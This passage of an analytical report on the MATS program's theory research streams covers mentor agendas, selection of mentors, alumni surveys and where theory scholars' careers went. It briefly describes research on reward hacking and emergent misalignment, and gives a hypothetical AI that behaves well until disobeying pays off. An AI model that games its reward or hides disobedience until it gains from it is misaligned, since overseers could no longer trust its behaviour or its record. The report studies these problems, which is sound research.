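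Karwowski and colleagues prove that an early-stopping rule based on this geometry avoids the harm, and they bound how much reward is lost by stopping early. They also derive a training method that maximizes the worst-case reward when the true goal is uncertain, much as Kosoy's agents do. The paper includes experiments, but its theorems don't depend on them, so it counts as theory. Its main practical weakness is that the designer must know a limit on how far the reward is from the true goal, and a designer who could measure that reliably would already know a lot about the goal.

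### Cooperation and formal models

Jesse Clifton mentored in three consecutive cohorts, from winter 2022–23 to winter 2023–24, and Caspar Oesterheld joined him in the last. Kidd described their subject as cooperation mechanisms, ways for AI systems with different goals to avoid harmful conflict.

In an example from game theory, each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Suppose each submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Both get 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But the cooperation is fragile, because even a harmless difference between the two programs ends it.

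David Dalrymple, known as davidad, joined in winter 2023–24. He wants to build mathematical models of the world in which people can prove that an AI's actions are safe. He asked applicants which definition of a stochastic hybrid system they liked best and why. Such a system usually changes smoothly but sometimes jumps, and its behavior is partly random. One example is a room that slowly cools until a slightly unreliable thermostat turns on the heating.

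### What the 2026 streams study

MATS describes eight streams on its Theory track page for autumn 2026 but mostly omits the mentors' full names, so some of the names here come from other sources. The descriptions cover the mentors' plans, not scholars' results. The summer 2026 cohort finished only in August and the autumn one has just begun, so theorems from either could take a while to appear.

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, studies when one learner should trust another. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, he argues that people should judge a safety technique by the argument for its safety. He concedes that nobody can prove safety without assumptions, but says researchers can keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously. He also thinks observations are a weaker guide to intelligent agents than to other things, because an agent can break a previously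 reliable pattern.

One simple definition is that Alice trusts Bob's forecasts if she adopts whatever probability he gives:

P(rain, according to Alice | Bob says *p*) = *p*.

If it rained on 700 of the 1,000 days when Bob said 70%, Alice has good reason to trust him about rain. But suppose Bob forecasts whether an AI will follow its instructions, and the AI behaves well until it has something to gain from disobeying. Bob's record could be perfect until the AI first disobeys, which is when Alice most needs him to be right. A theory of trust has to explain what Alice should know about Bob and the AI besides their records.

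The multi-agent stream is probably Richard Ngo's, since MATS's page *Richard Ngo* describes the same subject. Ngo worked on alignment at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI. He wants a theory of "coalitional agency", which would explain how smaller agents combine into a larger one and how the larger agent changes its members' values.

A standard voting paradox shows why this needs a theory of its own. Three members rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A coalition that decides by majority would pay a little each time to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up where it started with less money. The coalition's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent, so a theory of agents with one fixed set of goals doesn't describe it.

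At ARC, scholars look for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. For example, a tiny network might add two random inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If both inputs follow a standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√π, or about 0.564. Anyone who knows how the network works can calculate this without running it. An estimate from 100 test runs would typically be off by about 0.08.

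Calculation has a bigger advantage with rare failures. A million tests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a billion runs, whereas an explanation of the mechanism might reveal it. But exact calculation is infeasible for a network with billions of parameters, and it is hard to find approximations that do better than testing.

Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who run the research organization Simplex, are extending their finding that networks represent an ideal predictor's beliefs geometrically. They now report that networks also break their world into parts and learn abstractions. Splitting a world into parts greatly reduces the number of probabilities a predictor has to track. If ten independent sources each have three hidden states, a predictor needs 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 probabilities to treat them as one system, but only 20, two per source, to treat them separately. Riechers and Shai's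 interest in abstractions overlaps with Wentworth's, though their stream is a borderline case of theory.

Another stream uses much simpler models to explain odd behavior in large ones. Its subjects include emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts behaving badly elsewhere, and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted. The mentor plans to extend the RL perceptron, a one-layer network that learns from rewards.

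The perceptron is useful because one number can replace thousands of weights. If a perceptron is learning to match the yes-or-no decisions of a hidden "teacher" network, and the angle between their weights is *θ* degrees, the two agree on a random input with probability 1 − *θ*/180. At 60 degrees they agree two times in three, so a perceptron rewarded only for ten correct decisions in a row gets the reward in about 1.7% of attempts. At 26 degrees it gets the reward in about 21%. A theorist can then write an equation for how *θ* changes during training and look for the conditions under which learning stalls or goes wrong. A result from such a small model is only a hypothesis about large ones, but it may help experimenters decide what to look for.

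Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise's stream uses probabilistic proofs, in which a checker accepts a tiny chance of error in return for much less work. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and got *C*. Repeating the calculation by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column *r* of 0s and 1s and test whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes about three million. A wrong answer passes each test at most half the time, so after 20 tests the chance of missing it is below one in a million. Very few of the tasks people give AI systems have such a simple test, so the stream has to find new proof constructions.

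The conceptual-reasoning stream's mentors expect AI to soon do most important work, including alignment research and advice on how to organize society. AI companies already have good reasons to improve skills such as coding, so the mentors want to improve skills that ordinary training neglects or even damages, for example by making models sycophantic. They focus on questions that have no answer key but on which people can still make progress through argument. One example is acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other's choices. This stream is probably borderline as theory, since showing that a model has become better at reasoning takes an experiment.

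The last stream is about AI welfare, specifically what makes something a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for its own sake) and how people could tell whether an AI system qualifies. The mentor may be Patrick Butlin, a philosopher on the winter 2025–26 list. The stream counts as theory because its results would be philosophical arguments. Unlike most alignment work, which is about what AI systems might do to people, it is mainly about what people might owe AI systems.

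### What "theory" came to include

MATS described nearly all its work as "theory" in 2022, then stopped using the word for a separate part of the program. In summer 2025 it had tracks on oversight, dangerous capabilities, interpretability, governance, security and agency, but none on theory. The agency track was the closest to theory. MATS's *AI Agency* lists the track's subjects as modeling optimal agents and how agents interact, but a stream led by Andreea Bobu and Andi Peng dealt with AI agents that learn to do tasks for and around people.

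Theory was a track again by 2026, with a different mix of subjects. The earlier theorists mostly studied agents in the abstract, including how they form concepts, pursue goals and deal with one another. Of the eight streams in 2026, only Demski's and the multi-agent stream clearly continue that work. Three are about neural networks, and the others cover proofs, AI reasoning and welfare. Winter 2022–23 had four streams on agent foundations, so the number has halved, even though the theory track now has eight streams in all. Some of the newer subjects may be more promising, but someone who wanted to become a theorist like Wentworth or Kosoy had fewer streams to apply to.

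### Theory's share of mentors and projects

Theorists' share of the known mentor lists fell as the program grew. Hubinger and Wentworth were two of the seven mentors in summer 2022 (29%). The share was the same that winter, when five of 17 mentors worked on theory. It then fell to two of 15 in summer 2023 (13%) and four of 23 in winter 2023–24 (17%). Of the 46 mentors confirmed for winter 2025–26, only Butlin was clearly a theorist (2%). Including the four borderline mentors raises the share to 11%. That list was incomplete, and several cohorts are missing, so the decline may not have been steady.

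Theory's share of scholars was probably even smaller, because some empirical mentors had unusually large groups. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda took ten of the 63 scholars, all for interpretability. MATS reported in 2026 that he had worked with about 60 scholars in total, roughly the size of the summer 2023 cohort.

In summer 2023, about a third of final projects were evaluations or demonstrations of what AI models could do, and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside a network. The rest, at least 47%, covered agent foundations, activation engineering (steering a model by changing its internal numbers), cooperative AI and several other subjects. MATS lists 18 papers from that cohort, and Karwowski's is the only one whose main contribution is theoretical. This count probably understates theory's share, since theorists take longer to finish and often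 publish on forums.

Kidd called the next cohort, winter 2023–24, the most dominated by empirical research so far. Interpretability was the subject of 52% of presentations, and the retrospective puts mechanistic interpretability alone at 37% of talks. MATS considered this too much and planned a different balance for summer 2024. Kidd gave these shares of scholars' research:

| Subject | Winter 2023–24 | Planned for summer 2024 |
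|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
| Everything else | 21% | 21% |

I calculated the last row from the other three. MATS planned to cut interpretability by nine percentage points and evaluations by one, and to give all ten to oversight and control, most of which is also experimental. Theory, governance and everything else would still make up a fifth of the program.

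### How MATS chooses mentors

Mentors bring their own agendas, so MATS largely decides how much theory it supports when it selects them. Prospective mentors fill in a form, which the program's executives review. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* describes the aim as supporting people whose research has a high chance of reducing catastrophic risk from AI, while spreading support over a range of "research bets" in case some fail. An unusual agenda can also have what MATS calls exploration value, because it may help the field find a new way of thinking about the problem.

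For winter 2023–24, MATS also considered how its choice of mentors would affect the whole field. A mentor who could easily recruit through a university might gain little from MATS. MATS also worried that, with about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, too many mentors of one kind could unintentionally change the field's composition. Both considerations could favor theorists outside universities, like Wentworth.

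After choosing the mentors, the executives divided up the scholars. Money was short in both 2023 cohorts, so they gave each place to the mentor with whom they thought one more scholar would do the most good, up to the number each mentor wanted. For example, a newcomer might get their first scholar after an experienced mentor had four but before that mentor had eight. A theorist chosen as a mentor could therefore get fewer scholars than they wanted.

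Funders also affected how many scholars MATS could take, because their enthusiasm for the mentors partly determined how much money it received. For later cohorts, MATS planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help it compare agendas.

### The argument over quick feedback

Readers criticized MATS's choices from opposite directions. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, written before the summer 2023 cohort, complained that much alignment research on LessWrong was closer to philosophy than to science. Its writer thought researchers built long arguments on intuitions instead of established theories, so their results didn't accumulate. The letter asked for many more seminars on the philosophy and methods of science, and its writer later suggested that the field needed only about five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment.

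One reader replied that engineers can run experiments quickly, which makes it harder for them to stay wrong. A MATS organizer wrote that the program already taught originality, partly by having scholars break problems down as if they had infinite computing power. The organizer also saw some chance that alignment would need "radically new paradigms", which would be a reason to support more approaches.

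When MATS published the summer 2023 project figures, another reader had the opposite worry and suspected that the program favored projects with clear feedback and easily judged results over more speculative and neglected work. Asked what the shares should be, the reader suggested perhaps half the reported figures or less, especially for evaluations and demonstrations. Half would have been about 17% for evaluations and 10% for mechanistic interpretability.

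Kidd disagreed that this was a distortion. He wrote that MATS was then mainly a program for prosaic alignment, which means making AI systems built with current methods safe, so most of its projects should be of that kind. He thought projects that often "touch reality" usually had the highest expected value. MATS supported speculative agendas primarily for what they might reveal and as a hedge. He pointed out that the summer 2023 cohort had included agent foundations and several other new or neglected subjects.

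His reply is a good defense of running mostly experiments, but it doesn't show how large the hedge should be. That depends on how likely current methods are to fail and whether a few more theorists would help if they did, and neither side gave an estimate. Projects with quick feedback are also easier for funders to judge, whatever their value. Kidd acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors. He said MATS largely agreed with those priorities but was looking for other donors to support more speculative research.

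Kidd also said that MATS had turned away only about two people who offered to mentor, so it can't have rejected many theorists. But the number of volunteers depends partly on whom MATS invites. It approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It contacted 25 for the two cohorts from summer 2024 and heard from seven more who were willing. By that spring, it had at least four governance mentors for the summer. Kidd didn't mention a similar search for theorists in those discussions.

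## What surveys of all MATS alumni show and leave out

MATS has surveyed its former scholars at least twice, and it also advertises the percentage who still work on AI safety. All of these figures combine the streams. They show roughly how many scholars stayed in the field, but a theorist who now runs experiments counts as a success in all of them.

### The 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts, from the pilot to summer 2023, what they had done since the program. Seventy-two people, or 46%, responded. Two in five respondents had no degree above a bachelor's, another two in five had a master's, and the rest had doctorates. The most recent alumni had finished the main program less than a year earlier, so for many of them the survey recorded only a first step after MATS.

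About 35 respondents (49%) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control. Control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. Only one (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS published only the percentages, so these headcounts are calculated from them.

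MATS adds the first two groups together and reports that 78% were doing alignment work. That is a fair measure of what alumni were trying to do. But independent research can range from a funded year on a hard problem to a few months of writing posts while applying for jobs, so the 49% is a better measure of how many had found a position.

The other 16 people are harder to classify. One respondent was a postdoc who worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had gone back to a doctorate at Imperial College and was trying to base it on an idea from the 3.1 extension, which might or might not count as alignment research. At least one worked on AI policy for the US government, but the report's text gives no percentage for policy.

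About 39 respondents (54%) had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. When asked how MATS had helped, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize. Through MATS, 63% had met a research collaborator. Fellow scholars were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value for 82%, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Theory streams were a minority in most of these cohorts, so a theorist's fellow scholars were mostly experimenters.

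About 49 of the 72 respondents (68%) had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS gives a figure of 45% for such posts. This is probably a share of those who had published, since 22 out of 49 rounds to 45% and no whole number out of 72 does. When MATS asked whether the work would have existed without the program, 78% answered that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. It would be more useful to know how many chose "probably", because "possibly" is an easy answer to give.

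### The corrected capabilities figure

MATS originally put the share of alumni working on capabilities at 7%, or five people. Two of the five hadn't completed the program before winter 2023–24 and should not have been counted. Two more first answered in September 2024, after the period the report covers. Removing all four left one person out of 72. Kidd notes in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that adding back the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. He considers that figure misleading because it would include only the late respondents who worked on capabilities and leave out several others.

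His reasoning is right, and the difference is small either way. The three people's descriptions of their jobs are more informative. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of a model's training. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third worked on safety startups at an incubator, which most people wouldn't call capabilities work. Kidd adds that scholars on safety teams at the large AI companies generally chose "alignment/control", and that some also chose "capabilities". Two people with the same job could therefore give different answers.

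### What the missing 85 could change

If the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't reply. This fits the cohort sizes of 5, 31, 58 and about 60, which add up to roughly 154.

About 56 of the respondents were doing alignment work. If *r* is the share of non-respondents who were too, then the share for all alumni is

(56 + 85*r*) / 157.

| Non-respondents still in alignment | All alumni still in alignment |
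|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 26% | 50% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% (same as respondents) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

If MATS had picked the 72 at random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points in each direction, but the alumni chose whether to respond. Someone who has gone back to an ordinary software job has little reason to fill in a form about their alignment career, so *r* is probably below 78%. But someone with a demanding job at an AI company may not answer either, and the share of all alumni in alignment would be as low as 36% only if every non-respondent had left. A majority of all alumni are in alignment if just over a quarter of the non-respondents stayed, which seems very likely, though any more exact estimate would be a guess.

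MATS could easily look up most alumni's jobs, which would be much more accurate than a guess. In 2024 it acknowledged that the survey data were incomplete, and said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up and would share the results. It doesn't seem to have published results for each person. Its later percentages may come from that research, but MATS hasn't said so.

### From 80% to 75%

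Eric Dhan, of the MATS operations staff, gave a higher figure in a call for applications he circulated for summer 2026. He wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups.

The cutoff is sensible, because counting people still on the funded extension as "working in AI safety" would show little about where they go when the funding ends. But *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* drops the cutoff and applies "about 80%" to alumni in general. The first six cohorts, up to summer 2024, had about 300 places, while MATS counted 446 people by then. So 80% could mean about 240 people or about 357.

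MATS's home page also omitted the cutoff. In mid-2026, MATS gave the share there as 80% and the total as more than 527 researchers, and by then described their field as "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The newest available figures are a 75% share and a total of 631, from a version of the page from August 2026 or later.

The drop from 80% to 75% is bigger than it looks if both percentages cover all alumni. The number working in the field would have grown by only 51, from about 422 (80% of 527) to about 473 (75% of 631), while the total grew by 104. That would mean that only about half of the new alumni had jobs in the field, or that some earlier alumni had left it. It is at least as likely that the drop comes from how MATS produced the figures. The 80% stayed the same while the total rose from 446 to 527, so MATS may not have recalculated it for a while. MATS may also have changed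 who counts as an alumnus, and including fellows from the summer 2026 cohort, who had barely had time to look for work, could have lowered the percentage.

MATS doesn't describe its method on either version of the home page or on the alumni page, so nobody outside MATS can tell which explanation is right. The alumni page has profiles and testimonials from selected alumni, many of whom run organizations or work at well-known ones. To check the 75%, a reader would need to know when MATS did the count, whether it surveyed alumni or looked them up, and how it handled people it couldn't trace. Excluding those people from the total would raise the percentage, and they are probably the most likely to have left.

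The 80% figure also depends on what counts as the field, which now includes policy, biosecurity and data center security, as the program does. The 2024 survey's 78% came from two narrower categories and a smaller group of people, so the two figures don't confirm each other, even though they are close.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people from cohorts 1.0 to 8.1 answered. MATS doesn't seem to have published a report on the answers, but the unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions that appeared in May 2026 has a short chapter on them.

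The chapter contradicts itself too often for any of its percentages to be reliable. Its table shows between 83% and 100% of respondents at AI safety organizations, depending on the cohort, with an average of about 95%, but the text below it gives "50–80%+". The table also lists all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, and 17 of the same 18 at safety organizations. A few people might reasonably count as both, but it's unlikely that almost a whole cohort would, so the columns may record something other than current employers. According to the text, alumni named skills less often than connections and stronger résumés, but skills come first in the list of answers, with 32 mentions to 30 for résumés and 24 for connections.

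*MATS fellow selection*, the front page of the same analysis, warns against treating the survey as unbiased, because alumni chose whether to respond, and engaged and successful alumni were more likely to. It recommends using the results as an upper bound. The response rate was also lower than in 2024, at about 28% if MATS had roughly 446 alumni at the time. Even if every respondent worked in AI safety, the share for all alumni could be anywhere from about 28% to 100%.

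The analysis also covers only people whose latest cohort was 4.0 or later, because earlier application data weren't available. This removed 17 of the 123 respondents. Wentworth's summer 2022 stream and the four agent-foundations streams of winter 2022–23 came before cohort 4.0, so the analysis excludes their scholars unless they returned for a later cohort. Kosoy's second group of scholars was in cohort 5.0, but the analysis includes only ten respondents from 5.0 and its extension, and they could all have come from other streams.

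### Why none of this counts theorists

Suppose the 2024 survey had reached everyone and everyone had answered honestly. It still wouldn't show how many theorists stayed in theory, because MATS sorted jobs by their purpose and by whether the person had an employer. Here is how some typical jobs would come out:

| Job | Category in the 2024 survey | Category in this report |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about agents at a non-profit | Working on alignment/control | Stayed in theory |
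| Running interpretability experiments at an AI company | Working on alignment/control | Moved to empirical research |
| Proving theorems about agents on a personal grant | Independent alignment research | Stayed in theory |
| Training small networks on a personal grant | Independent alignment research | Moved to empirical research |
| Advising a government on AI | Unclear | Moved to policy |

Theorists may be more common among the independent researchers, since few organizations hire people to work on agent foundations. But many experimenters work independently too, so the 29% can't be used to estimate how many alumni do theory. The publication figures don't separate theorists from experimenters either. For example, Baker's experiment on rotating a network and Matolcsi's review of infra-Bayesianism were both posts on the same forum.

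MATS also didn't break the results down by stream. If 30 of the 157 alumni had come from theory streams (an invented but plausible number) and had answered like everyone else, about 14 would have replied, and 11 of those would have been doing alignment work. MATS would have published the same 78% whether all 11 were still proving theorems or had all switched to experiments. Counting the 16 who didn't reply, anywhere from none to 27 of the 30 could have stayed in theory.

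Three of the written answers touch on theory. One respondent described their job as "prosaic agent foundations" on a team at MIRI, so at least one person from the first four cohorts was doing something close to theory in 2024. Another planned to apply game theory and decision theory to AI safety during a doctorate. A third was doing empirical work on how to break neural networks into parts, hoping this would eventually allow agent foundations to "start properly". MATS chose which answers to print and left out names and streams, so they can't be used to estimate the share of alumni who work on theory, and readers can't tell whether any of these three had a theory mentor.

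The report names four organizations that respondents said they had founded: Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. Only Timaeus is close to theory, and Jesse Hoogland, who runs it, later led a stream that is a borderline case under the definition used here.

MATS knows which stream each scholar attended, so it could fill most of this gap with one table showing scholars' current work by stream. If the table relied on survey answers, it would be unreliable for the smallest streams. Kosoy's two cohorts included at least four scholars, and at the 2024 response rate about two of those four would have replied.

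## Where the theory scholars went, person by person

MATS hasn't published its scholars' careers by stream, so this count relies on public evidence about individuals, which places nine people in theory streams between the pilot and winter 2023–24. Three have a known current job. One does empirical research at Anthropic, one forecasts how AI will develop, and one runs MATS. None of the three still works mainly on theory. The current jobs of the other six are unknown, so the share of the nine who stayed in theory could be anything from 0% to 67%.

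### Who counts, and as what

The count includes people if MATS, their mentor, their résumé or their own research connects them with a theory mentor's stream. An interest in the mentor's subject isn't enough. In *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*, Kosoy thanks William Brewer for helping to record the talks she gave her scholars, but she doesn't say he was one of them, so the count leaves him out. Mentors chose again before the main research began, so the count also leaves out anyone who appears only in the online training, such as Rohan, who kept the diary of Wentworth's workshops.

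Each person gets one of five codes:

| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Theory | Work whose main results are definitions, proofs or conceptual arguments |
| Empirical research | Alignment work whose main evidence comes from experiments on trained models |
| Policy, forecasting or field-building | Advocacy, governance research, predictions about AI, and running programs or funds |
| Outside AI safety | Any other job or course of study, including work on AI capabilities |
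| Unknown | Current work not established |

The code depends on what people work on, not who employs them. Coding everyone at MIRI as theory, for example, would misclassify Peter Barnett and Naci Cankaya. Kidd called the work of Barnett and four other researchers there "empirical agent foundations", but also wrote in 2024 that Barnett was exploring technical governance, the technical side of regulating AI. The MATS home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, lists Cankaya, another alumnus, under MIRI in 2026. Cankaya works on ways to verify that countries are keeping to agreements about AI.

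People with several roles get the code for their main one, and doctoral students get the code that fits their research. "Current" means 2026, and an undated profile takes the date of the page it appears on. That date can be wrong, because pages can keep old profiles. MATS's home page lists Cody Rushing at Redwood Research, but the text below describes Rushing as an undergraduate who plans to continue a project in the fall. The same page lists Robert Krzyzanowski under Poseidon Research but quotes him calling himself an independent researcher.

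Where possible, the count also includes what people were doing about a year after their program. A publication can show this even when no job is listed, but it is weaker evidence because papers often come out months after the work, and that work may not have been the person's main occupation.

"Unknown" means only that someone's current work wasn't identified. For the six people with this code, the search found nothing later than research from the first year or so after their program. Some of them may well have a public profile that shows what they do now.

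### Finding the names

The three confirmed Wentworth scholars, Thomas Larsen, Garrett Baker and Jeremy Gillen, all took part in summer 2022. MATS lists Wentworth as Larsen's mentor, and Baker lists him as a mentor on his résumé. Gillen and Larsen are credited on LessWrong with *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022), which opens with a note that they produced it in that summer's program "under John Wentworth". They explain some existing mathematics of extremely wide neural networks, including how to calculate which functions such a network favors before training. They conclude that this reveals "Unfortunately, not too much" about alignment.

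Wentworth must have had more scholars than these, since just two of the three-person teams he describes in *MATS Models* would make six people. The most likely fourth is JamesH, who joined Larsen and Gillen in writing the proposal to test Kosoy's definition of an agent. But people can write a post together without sharing a mentor, so JamesH is not in the count.

Four people were in Kosoy's streams. David Matolcsi and Yegreg were in her first cohort, in winter 2022–23, and Ali Cataltepe and hannagabor were in her second, a year later. The evidence for hannagabor is the weakest in the count. It is a post that hannagabor wrote from one of Kosoy's drafts during a MATS scholarship, dated May 2024, about two months after the second cohort's main program ended.

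Larsen is the only confirmed scholar from Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar's MIRI stream. The mentor lists help narrow down who else might have been in it. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists Soares, Hebbar, Kosoy and Wentworth. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* lists Hebbar and Wentworth but not Soares or Kosoy, so anyone who attended only that summer probably didn't work with Soares or Kosoy. But mentors can join after the announcement, as Kosoy did the following winter.

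Kidd calls Barnett a MATS alumnus but doesn't name his mentor. The totals therefore exclude him, though he seems likely to have been in the MIRI stream.

Hebbar may have been a scholar before he became a mentor. LessWrong's list of posts connected with MATS includes one of his from February 2022, during the pilot, when Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. If the post came from the program, Hebbar went from scholar to mentor in less than a year.

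However, being on that list doesn't prove that someone was in the cohort. Five people have posts on it from between November 2021 and February 2022: Hebbar, Oliver Sourbut, Cameron Berg, and two who write as L Rudolf L and CallumMcDougall. Kidd, who was in the pilot, remembers a cohort of five including himself, so at least one of the other five can't have been in it. Some of them probably did only the pilot's opening weeks of reading and writing. The count leaves out all five of these people.

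The count also includes Kidd himself and Johannes Treutlein, whom Hubinger mentored in summer 2022. It leaves out Hubinger's later streams because they moved toward experiments. No scholars are confirmed for the other theory mentors of those years, Jesse Clifton, Caspar Oesterheld and David Dalrymple.

| Scholar | Stream and cohort | About a year later | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | Wentworth, 2.0; Soares, 3.0 | Unknown | Forecasting |
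| Jeremy Gillen | Wentworth, 2.0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Garrett Baker | Wentworth, 2.0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| David Matolcsi | Kosoy, 3.0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yegreg | Kosoy, 3.0 | Theory | Unknown |
| Ali Cataltepe | Kosoy, 5.0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| hannagabor | Kosoy, 5.0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ryan Kidd | Hubinger, 1.0 | Field-building | Field-building |
| Johannes Treutlein | Hubinger, 2.0 | Theory | Empirical research |

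### Where to put Thomas Larsen

Larsen arguably belongs to three streams. He started with Wentworth, then proposed a project on Kosoy's mathematics, and spent the next winter with Soares. According to MATS, he has said that without the program he would have been learning infra-Bayesianism on his own.

Larsen counts once, under Wentworth. Kosoy's stream is easy to rule out, because she only learned of his project by reading the post about it. The choice between Wentworth and Soares is less clear, but Larsen was in Wentworth's stream first. Scholars are counted in their first theory stream because they have already had one mentor's training by the time they reach a second. Moving Larsen to Soares would change both mentors' rows but not the overall total. Wentworth would have two scholars, both with unknown jobs, and Soares would have one, who had left theory.

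MATS describes his current roles as researcher at the AI Futures Project and guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants. The count classes both as policy. The AI Futures Project forecasts how AI will develop, and although a forecast can be conceptual and use mathematics, the count puts it with policy because it predicts events. Grant-making has the same code, so the classification doesn't depend on which role takes up more of his time.

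His job a year after his summer with Wentworth is unknown. MATS lists his jobs in order but without dates, so in September 2023 he could have been at either of his first two employers, which would get different codes.

### From proofs to policy, experiments and management

While he was a MATS scholar, Larsen wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety, so his interests already extended well beyond his mentors' agendas. He continued his MATS research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on AI safety. He later joined the AI Futures Project, having moved from mathematics to political advocacy to forecasting in about four years. He is the only confirmed Wentworth or Soares scholar whose career can be traced to 2026 in this count.

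Treutlein moved from theory to experiments. After his summer with Hubinger, he began a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. His theorems about honest forecasting appeared at a conference in 2023, about a year after the program, so his work at that point is coded as theory. He may have moved on to other work before the paper came out, since related posts were on LessWrong by January. According to MATS, he has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic since 2024. Researchers in this area look for weaknesses in the methods meant to keep AI models safe, and their evidence comes mainly from trained models.

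This is the only confirmed move from theory to empirical research in the count. It's unclear whether Baker made the same move, because his current work is unknown. He rotated the parameters of a neural network, but he did that during the program as part of Wentworth's stream, and Wentworth wanted an experimentalist in every team.

Kidd went straight from the pilot into running the program. Within a year he was signing MATS's calls for applications, so his code is the same at both dates.

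Gillen published his post on soft optimization in January 2023, a few months after his summer with Wentworth, and then worked at MIRI. In 2024 Kidd wrote that he would have been excited for the agent-foundations research of Gillen, Hebbar, Barnett and two colleagues to continue at MIRI, which implies that it had ended. Barnett turned to technical governance, but where Gillen went isn't established.

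Even the MIRI period is hard to classify. Kidd's label, "empirical agent foundations", suggests using experiments to answer theoretical questions. If that is accurate, the work is probably a borderline case of empirical research, but the label alone isn't enough to confirm this.

Yegreg was still doing theory a year after Kosoy's first cohort, when the article on quantum mechanics appeared. Kosoy said in October 2023 that one scholar from that cohort had a long-term position working on her agenda, so at least one of them had paid work in theory about eight months after the program. That scholar, who is unnamed, could have been Yegreg, Matolcsi or somebody else, so adding this person to the count might count Yegreg twice.

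Some of the best evidence of lasting interest in theory comes from people whose streams aren't confirmed. Magdalena Wache, Leon Lang and Matthias Mayer all have posts from between September 2022 and January 2023 on LessWrong's MATS list, and all three contributed to Scott Garrabrant's theory of factored sets, whose published version appeared in 2024. Wache learned to write about the theory in one of Wentworth's workshops. If Wentworth mentored all three, he had six known scholars instead of three, and half of them were doing theory about two years later. But attending his workshop didn't make someone his research scholar, and a paper from 2024 doesn't show what its contributors are doing in 2026.

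### The totals

| Stream | Theory | Empirical research | Policy, forecasting or field-building | Outside AI safety | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Kosoy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Soares and Hebbar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hubinger, 1.0 and 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clifton, Oesterheld and Dalrymple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

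The row for Soares and Hebbar is empty because Larsen appears under Wentworth.

If *T* of *N* people are in theory and *U* are unknown, the true share lies between

*T*/*N* and (*T* + *U*)/*N*.

Here that gives 0/9 and 6/9, or 0% and 67%. Excluding the unknowns gives 0 of 3, which is also 0% but sounds far more certain than it is. The range is 0% to 67% for Wentworth's stream alone and 0% to 100% for Kosoy's, so the count gives no information about whether Kosoy's scholars stayed. If Hubinger's early streams don't belong here, removing Kidd and Treutlein leaves seven scholars and a range of 0% to 86%.

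Finding out the job of any one of the six would narrow the overall range by 11 percentage points. For example, the range would become 11% to 67% if Gillen were working on theory, or 0% to 56% if he had left.

Even if the three known careers were a random sample, they would be weak evidence about the rest. If half of all theory scholars had stayed in theory, three picked at random would include none of them one time in eight (0.5³). If 63% had stayed, this would still happen about one time in twenty.

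The one-year figures look better for theory. Yegreg and Treutlein were in theory, Kidd was in field-building, and the other six are unknown, so between 22% and 89% of the nine were in theory. The minimum is higher than the current one because Treutlein has since left theory and Yegreg's current work is unknown. Treutlein is the only one of the nine whose code is known to have changed between the two dates.

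Whether the scholars "left" also depends on whether that means leaving technical alignment research or leaving AI safety altogether. People who move into policy work, forecasting or field-building stop doing technical alignment research but still work on AI safety. A campaigner for AI legislation or an organizer of a research program may be trying to prevent the same disasters as a theorist. The table gives the totals under both definitions, with theory on its own for comparison.

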